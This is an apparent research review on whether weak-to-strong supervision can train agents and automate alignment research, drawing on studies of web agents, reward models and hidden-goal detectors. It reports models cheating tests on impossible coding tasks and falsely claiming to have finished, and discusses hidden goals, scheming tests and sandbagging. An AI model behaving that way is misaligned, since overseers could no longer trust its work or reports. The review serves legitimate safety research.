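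where $N$ is the number of preference pairs, $C$ is a constant, $\delta$ is the small probability that the bound fails and KL measures how far $\pi^*$ is from the weak agent. $\pi^*$ is a hypothetical agent that outperforms the expert-trained one and agrees with every preference pair. Such an agent is plausible when the environment ranks the trajectories. If the weak agent ranked them and made mistakes, a good agent would disagree with some of the pairs, and the proof would not apply.

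The study includes no ablation that removes the environment's scores, so it does not show how much of the recovered gap they account for. Two other studies suggest that the scores could account for a lot of it.

Song and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on WebShop without any demonstrations. They fine-tuned it on its own successful attempts, then trained it to prefer its higher-scoring attempts over its lower-scoring ones, which raised its score from 17.9 to 51.2. Expert demonstrations had brought the same model to 63.1, so the environment's scores alone, with no supervisor, gave about three quarters of that gain. This worked because the model already had some success on WebShop before training. On ALFWorld it scored zero, which would have left it no successes to learn from. A weak agent's attempts could help most in such cases, by showing the student some actions that work.

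Song and colleagues also found it hard to assign credit to individual steps, even with scores from the environment. An agent trained on whole trajectories scored 67.4 on WebShop. When they instead compared single actions, judging each by the final score that followed, the agent scored 62.8 with gentler training settings and 8.3 with the original ones. They suspect that final scores are too crude a measure of a single action's quality.

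### Choosing among a stronger agent's attempts

The second study, *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025), separates the environment's contribution more clearly, although it doesn't train the strong agent. It uses a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter agent to explore WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and estimates the value of each step from the scores of the attempts that passed through it. It then trains an 8-billion-parameter reward model to predict those values. At test time, an agent attempts each task five times and the reward model picks one attempt.

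With this help, a 70-billion-parameter agent's average score over nine kinds of task rose from 62.4 to 74.9. Smaller Llama agents gained less, with increases of 2.9 points for a 1-billion-parameter model and 8.8 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Xia and colleagues call this weak-to-strong generalization, but the agent that generated the training data differed from the 70-billion-parameter agent mainly in size. After fine-tuning, it scored 61.4 on WebShop and 71.6 on ALFWorld, where the 70-billion-parameter agent scored 63.4 and 73.3. The gap was large only on ScienceWorld (66.6 against 77.1).

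The team also used an 8-billion-parameter model as a judge without training it on the environment's scores. When it picked among five attempts by an agent of the same size, the average score was 52.1, compared with 52.7 for the agent's single default attempt. A reward model trained on only about 4,000 scored steps raised the average to 57.6, and the full training set raised it to 61.5. So almost all of the benefit came from training on the environment's scores. The untrained judge helped on some simpler tasks, such as looking up information with tools, but on ScienceWorld it lowered the average from 48.5 to 29.3.

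Even the trained reward model could misjudge an agent unlike the one it had learned from. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen agent scored 80.0 on the information-lookup tasks by itself and 48.3 when the reward model chose among its attempts. Xia and colleagues do not explain the drop. The reward model may have treated some of the Qwen agent's good actions as errors because they were unfamiliar.

### What a test without the environment's scores would need

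No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to use a weaker model alone to supervise a software, web or computer-use agent, though this is least certain for coding agents. Recent training methods still rely on feedback from software. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes a method that diagnoses a tool-using agent's errors from its failed trajectories, then generates new tasks that target those errors and that software can run. *Agent World Model* (2026) is closer to supervision by a model because a language model judges the outcome of each trajectory, but code checks support its judgment.

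Weak critiques might suit agents well because a critic does not have to judge a whole trajectory. Jin and colleagues have tested them only on short written tasks and list broader kinds of task as future work. Their training method would need another way to filter critiques on tasks where software cannot check the result.

The cheapest test would be to repeat Ye and colleagues' experiment with the weak agent ranking the attempts instead of the environment. The weak agent could still learn from expert demonstrations. The researchers would use the environment's scores only to evaluate the finished agents and to train the ceiling. They would also need

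- a student that has not trained on expert demonstrations, with its score recorded before any weak supervision,
- a naive student that imitates all of the weak agent's attempts,
- a student trained on random rankings, to show whether the weak agent's judgement contributes anything,
- and more test tasks, since it takes about 600 to bring the chance variation in a success rate near 50% down to two points.

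The weak agent should also judge some of the student's attempts. In Ye and colleagues' main design, the weak agent only supplies its own attempts, so the student never gets feedback on actions the weak agent would not have tried. Those actions are the hardest for a weak supervisor to judge, and they matter most in work such as research, where the environment doesn't return a score.

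## Whether the evidence extends to open-ended automated research

There is no automatic score for a finished research project. A reviewer reads the paper and judges whether the experiments support the conclusions, and may be wrong. If AI agents take over more research, people will have to train them on such judgements. One possible approach is weak-to-strong generalization, in which overseers train a capable model on their own imperfect judgement and rely on it to develop better judgement than theirs.

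Automating alignment research (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend) was part of the plan from the beginning. Burns and colleagues followed a proposal from Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team. Once a model could automate this research, developers would align it well enough to do the work safely, check it with the best tests available, and then have it work out how to align far more capable systems. Weak-to-strong training was a candidate for aligning this first model because Burns and colleagues expected the model to be superhuman in some important ways, so ordinary human feedback would probably not be enough. Leike later moved to Anthropic and worked on the automated-research experiment with Wen and colleagues. They write that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would make it possible to automate research on problems whose results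 software cannot grade.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that automating alignment research could go badly even if the agents never try to deceive anyone. The paper distinguishes between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts agree on what counts as right. A fuzzy task has no such criteria. The outcome-gradable tasks that Wen and colleagues gave their agents are at the crisp end.

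Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Few people could write down exactly what a bus looks like, but nearly everyone can recognise one in a photograph. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement about it is systematically flawed, and Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research is full of such tasks. Their historical example is the aether, a medium that 19th-century physicists widely believed light travelled through, without good evidence.

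### One safety claim

Suppose an agent wants to know whether a new model is hiding a goal from its developers. The agent trains ten small models to hide a goal, then builds a detector that reads a model's internal activations and flags nine of the ten. The detector does not flag the new model, which is far more capable than the small ones. The agent reports that the new model probably has no hidden goal.

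Most of this project is crisp, because software can run the code and count the alarms. The fuzzy part is the step from the small models to the new one. Say a reviewer thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance of a hidden goal, and knows that the detector never raises false alarms. If the detector misses one goal in ten, as it did on the small models, its silence lowers the chance to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8} \approx 2.4\%$$

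If it misses eight in ten on more capable models, the chance is still about 17%. The experiment didn't measure the miss rate on the new model, so the reviewer has to estimate it. Developers can't settle the matter by giving the model a chance to do serious harm and watching what happens.

Now suppose developers train a capable model to judge such claims, with human reviewers' verdicts as the weak labels. For the model to become a better judge than the reviewers, and for people to have good reason to rely on it, four things have to be true:

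- The model can already tell a sound inference from an unsound one, so training only has to elicit that ability.
- Training on the reviewers' verdicts brings out the model's own judgement instead of an imitation of theirs.
- Success on tasks with known answers is a good guide to success on research.
- Someone can find out whether the training worked.

The weak-to-strong experiments also assume a student that is not underperforming on purpose.

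### Research judgement and pretraining leakage

The model may already have good judgement, because judging work is usually easier than doing it. Burns and colleagues argue that a model able to write complicated code should also know whether the code does what the user asked. A model that can design a detector for hidden goals probably also knows a lot about how detectors fail. If so, the reviewers don't need to teach it anything, and a few hundred roughly correct verdicts might be enough to show it which question to answer.

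Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how much weak-to-strong generalization depends on what the student learned in pretraining. They used copies of two open models saved throughout pretraining, 154 of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and 317 of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo. They trained each copy to judge chat replies using labels from a supervisor with about one billion parameters. The earliest copies, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, did not beat their supervisor. In later copies, accuracy rose above the supervisor's, then levelled off and fluctuated.

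They also ran a linear probe on the copies. Its accuracy predicted how well the student would do better than the usual measure of pretraining progress did. For Pythia on harmlessness data, the probe accounted for about 90% of the variation in student performance. Part of this link probably follows from the setup, because the students were themselves linear classifiers on top of a frozen model.

This is good evidence for the elicitation argument, since the same weak labels helped a well-trained model but not a barely trained one. But weak labels didn't create the ability in models that lacked it, so a developer needs some reason to think that pretraining has already produced good research judgement. Yao and colleagues studied only helpfulness and harmlessness. They list mathematical reasoning and code as untested, and judging research is even further from their data.

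Today's experiments may also be too easy because of what Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. Pretraining text includes a huge amount of competent human work, so a student model has often been trained on good examples of the task or something close to it. Burns and colleagues think it very likely, for example, that simple science questions like those in one of their test sets appeared in some form in GPT-4's pretraining data. The text would contain no such examples of a superhuman ability. A model might instead develop one through reinforcement learning, and Burns and colleagues expect abilities learned this way to be harder to elicit.

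Their ImageNet experiment is a partial answer, because the students had never seen a class label and still beat their supervisor. But those students had learned from photographs, where the differences between a dog and a teapot are visible. It is much less clear that students can learn from text to tell good inferences about an untested model from bad ones.

How much leakage matters depends on what the model is for. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Leike doesn't think the field is ready to align systems smarter than people. He hopes for a model that does alignment research as well as people do and that people trust more than themselves to do it well, which he considers a much easier goal. If such a model is enough, leakage is not a flaw in the analogy, because the real model would also have read a great deal of strong human research. But if the first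 automated researcher has to be superhuman in important ways, as Burns and colleagues expected, it would need some judgement that no person has ever demonstrated.

Even at the human level, pretraining text may contain less research judgement than it seems to. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers usually publish their successes and leave out the promising ideas that failed. A model trained on every paper in a field has therefore seen many conclusions but few of the decisions behind them. They suggest that later agents could be trained on the logs of automated researchers, which record every dead end.

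In the detector's case, a well-read model would know the general arguments about whether results on small models carry over to large ones, and some examples where they did not. That probably makes it as good as a careful reviewer. But it can't have read the detector's miss rate on a model more capable than any that exists, because nobody has measured it.

### Copying the reviewers

Suppose human reviewers judge 100 experiments, getting 80 right and wrongly accepting the other 20 because they took results on small models at face value. A student trained on these verdicts could learn to judge experiments correctly, which would match 80 of its labels, or to predict the reviewers, which would match all 100. Predicting the reviewers therefore gives a lower training loss, so the student will learn to judge experiments correctly only if that is easier to learn.

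In the 2023 experiments, students often found their supervisors hard to imitate. A large model has had no reason to learn the quirks of a much smaller one, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. Human supervisors are easier to imitate, because a language model's pretraining consists largely of predicting what people write, including how they review and criticise each other's work. A future model is therefore likely to have a prominent representation of what a human would say, a problem Burns and colleagues call imitation saliency. They acknowledge that this difference may make their own results look better than they should. When they wrote the supervisor's verdict into the prompt, students recovered almost none of the performance gap. A model that knows people very well may copy them in a similar way without being shown their verdicts.

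A small model's errors also differ from reviewers' errors. If five reviewers are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right about 84% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 70% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. A student that averages over many verdicts benefits from independent mistakes in the same way. A small model's errors come mostly from its lack of ability, and many of them look like noise to a larger model. Reviewers in one field have read the same papers and learned the same methods, so they are more likely to make the same mistakes.

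Yao and colleagues' theory shows why errors with a pattern are the difficult ones. In their simplified model, they derive an upper bound on how far the student ends up from the correct answer. As training continues, the bound on the squared distance moves towards

$$\frac{7\delta G}{\mu} + \frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the training steps, $G$ limits the noise from individual examples, $\mu$ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the student towards the right answer, and $\phi$ is an upper limit on the supervisor's systematic bias. Smaller steps reduce the first part of the sum but not the second, which quadruples when $\phi$ doubles. The result holds only if the bias is fairly small. It is an upper limit on the error in a toy setting and doesn't give precise predictions for language models, but it fits the levelling-off in the Pythia and OLMo results.

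Bowkis and colleagues add that training on approval changes which errors remain. Suppose an agent's papers contain 100 errors, and reviewers would catch 70 of them. Training on the reviewers' verdicts removes 63 of those 70 and none of the other 30. The agent now makes 37 errors instead of 100, but 30 still get past the reviewers, as many as before. If training also makes some of the remaining errors harder to spot, more will get past.

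Agents may also make mistakes that no human reviewer would think to look for. One of their examples is an agent that tests a model for scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals) and names the file `scheming_test.py`, so the model can tell that it is being tested. A person would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not check for it.

Current models already show some signs of this problem. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished such a task 29% of the time. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that reinforcement learning discourages models from pointing out problems in their own work, because admitting them lowers their reward. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera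 Institute, said models are "better at saying things that sound right than things that are right." People can check the work in these examples, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

Human approval doesn't show that an answer is correct, but this alone doesn't establish that direct training on human feedback is insufficient for hard-to-supervise tasks. The weak labels in the 2023 experiments didn't show that answers were correct either, and students still learned to do better than their labels. The conclusion also depends on the student finding the reviewers' errors easy to learn. That is plausible for human reviewers, but the existing evidence comes mostly from small models.

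Supporters reply that the confidence loss still produced some recovery on a few tasks when the supervisor's verdict was in the prompt, so a student does not always copy its supervisor even when copying is easy. They add that the methods Wen and colleagues' agents found rely heavily on the strong model's own first reading and use the weak labels mainly to orient it. That limits how much the student can learn about its supervisor's habits, although a model pretrained on human text may share some of those habits before it sees any weak labels. If, like the reviewers, it tends to take results on small models at face value, its first reading of the detector experiment will agree with theirs, and nothing will correct the shared error.

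Burns and colleagues suggested a direct test in which children of about eight or nine supervise the strongest available models. The children would make human errors of a kind common in the models' training data, and adults would know the right answers. Later studies have mostly used small models as supervisors, so it remains unclear how much easier human errors are to copy than small models' errors.

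### From gradable tasks to research

Third, the proposal needs a link between tasks that researchers can score and research that they can't. The best evidence that agents can do useful alignment work comes from Chen and colleagues, whose agents developed methods for training ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models. The methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect benchmark score, with the lowest result for sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and the highest for reward hacking (exploiting a loophole in how success is measured). The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. They also mostly held up in Petri, an automated audit that uses conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour and that nobody had used to select the methods.

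One further experiment comes close to weak-to-strong supervision. The team had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which a general capability index rates slightly higher (158 against 156). After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best dataset, of around 2,400 examples, raised the early version's score on the audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The weaker model's data did improve the stronger one, but the gap between them was tiny, the early version had already had some alignment training, and the audit scored every attempt, so the weaker model never had to decide for itself which dataset was good.

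Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) narrowed their claim when they changed their paper's title from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The new title covers only failures that people already know how to describe. The authors say that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They did not check whether the gains survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they measured side effects only on mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following. If a failure has no benchmark, perhaps because it is new or very rare, the agents have no score to improve.

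The agents could also draw on earlier work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, extending a known approach. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization. Removing the agents' survey of earlier work lowered their score on sycophancy from 29.4% to 20.7%, although each condition was run only once. Open-ended research often has little relevant earlier work to survey.

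In the clearest test of agents on open-ended questions, however, the agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers from Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations chose two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave AI agents each paper's central question, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The papers' authors then graded the results, which avoided relying on overstretched peer reviewers.

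Chen and colleagues' agents could try a method, see its score and try again, about 150 times for each behaviour, whereas an agent working on an open-ended question has to judge its own progress.

Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have already settled on an answer may undervalue a different one. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* also can't show whether the agents lacked research judgement or had it and failed to use it. Weak supervision might help if they had it, but otherwise it has nothing to elicit from current models. Neither this study nor the main experiments of Chen and colleagues trained a researcher on weak labels, so their results compare how well agents do on the two kinds of task and don't measure how well students recover from poor supervision.

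Burns and colleagues found that training on easy problems with correct labels carried over to harder problems in some tasks but not others. They trained models on chess puzzles below various difficulty ratings, the lowest cutoff being 800. This raised accuracy over the full range of puzzles, but on puzzles rated 2000 or above the models did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well. The researchers could tell whether training had carried over only because they could score the hard problems too.

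Bowkis and colleagues see the same difficulty in a more deliberate version of the strategy, which trains an agent on a gradable task chosen to resemble the research task. For example, developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it learns to design better ones. Every prediction has a correct answer, so training is easy. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent learns to predict a bad measure. For the detector, developers could train a model to predict which small models will set it off. This predictor might become very accurate without learning anything about the new model.

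Bowkis and colleagues also consider the more general hope that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will eventually produce good performance on uncheckable ones. They associate this hope with a 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Writing might seem to support it, since models already write well and nobody can check an essay automatically. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people judge writing reliably, so models probably learned it from good human feedback. On their account, progress in writing is therefore weak evidence about tasks where the feedback is bad.

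Wen and colleagues question whether research taste matters as much as critics think. In their experiment, an elegant-sounding idea could do worse than a simple one, and trying many different ideas may work as well as choosing good ones. This is convincing when the ideas can be scored afterwards. It doesn't help with the detector, where the problem is knowing whether a method worked, rather than finding one.

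#### Adding up the evidence

A benchmark score averages results over many separate questions, whereas a safety assessment draws one conclusion from many experiments that often share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues regard drawing that conclusion as one of the hardest tasks to supervise, because the conclusion can be badly wrong even when each experiment is sound.

Suppose agents build five detectors for hidden goals and test them all on small models, and none of them flags a new model. Before these results, the chance that the new model had a hidden goal was 20%. Suppose also that there is a 25% chance that no detector developed on small models works on the new model, and that otherwise each one independently misses one hidden goal in ten. Each detector then has an overall miss rate of 32.5%. Treating the five results as independent would lower the chance of a hidden goal to about 0.1%.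 The correct figure is about 6%, because all five can fail together, and five more detectors of the same kind would barely change it.

Automation could make this worse, because agents that are copies of one model share its blind spots and can produce more papers than anyone has time to compare. A model that correctly judged whether each experiment was sound could still get the overall assessment wrong by a factor of sixty.

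In other fields, later work usually exposes such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment lacks a safe way to find them, since a mistake might come to light only after developers have deployed a dangerous model. Leike conceded in January 2026 that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because current models aren't really superhuman. Success with current models is therefore weaker evidence about the superhuman models that weak supervision is meant for.

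### Measuring success without a ceiling

Calculating PGR requires a strong ceiling model trained on correct labels, and nobody has such labels for judging research. Without them, developers can measure how often the student disagrees with the reviewers, but not how often it is right when it disagrees. A student that has learned to avoid the reviewers' mistakes and one that has learned the task badly could disagree with the reviewers equally often.

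Burns and colleagues suggest signs of good generalization that can be checked without labels. The student should be able to disagree with its supervisor, its answers should be logically consistent, and training shouldn't have to change the model very much. These signs are useful for catching failures but can't confirm success, because a model that always takes results on small models at face value is perfectly consistent.

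Bowkis and colleagues propose two substitutes for the missing labels. The first is questions that specialists can grade but non-specialists can't. Non-specialists would stand in for the human overseers, and specialists would supply the correct answers for scoring and for training the ceiling model. For the detector, the non-specialists might judge 100 experiments on hidden goals, and a student would train on their verdicts about other experiments. If the non-specialists judge 60 of the 100 correctly, the student 72 and the ceiling model 80, PGR is 0.6.

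This would be a much closer test than the existing ones, since the supervisors would be people and the task would be research. With 100 questions, though, the 12-point gain has a standard error of about 6.6 points if the two sets of mistakes are independent, so it would be weaker evidence than it looks. A bigger problem is that the specialists' shared errors would count as correct answers. If specialists also trust results on small models too readily, a student that didn't would lose marks.

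The other substitute is finished research whose results came out after the student's training data ends, so the student can't have read them. The correct answer then comes from an experiment instead of a specialist's opinion. Developers could look for cases in which researchers tested a detector on small models and later tried it on a larger one. The reviewers and the student would see only the first experiment, and the outcome of the second would show which of them had judged it better. The reviewers must not already know that outcome, or their verdicts would no longer be weak.

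There may not be many such cases for any one kind of question. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using older, weaker models, because more results have appeared since their training data ended. This provides more test cases but a less capable student, and Yao and colleagues found evidence that weak supervision can fail entirely when the student has had too little pretraining. Finished research is also a biased sample, because the questions researchers managed to settle are likely to be easier than the ones they didn't.

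Both substitutes could at least show whether the training works where people can check it. Researchers could also measure copying by counting how often the student repeats the reviewers' mistakes when the correct answer is known. They could also test a third possibility, improving the labels before training. Scalable oversight does this by giving people AI assistance or breaking a hard question into parts that are easier to judge. Burns and colleagues regard it as complementary to weak-to-strong training. Bowkis and colleagues warn that some of the parts will still need difficult judgements, such as how much a result on small models matters, and that existing methods have no good way to recombine parts whose uncertainties are linked.

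Agents may also produce arguments that specialists can't follow. Wen and colleagues found their agents' methods easy to understand, but expect this to change if developers reward only results, and suggest also training agents to keep their methods understandable. Specialists can't grade an argument they can't follow, so only a later result can show whether it was right. For the detector, that would mean testing it on a comparable model that researchers know has a hidden goal. They could train one on purpose, as they did with the small models, but they would first need a model that capable and would have to be confident that they could experiment on it safely.
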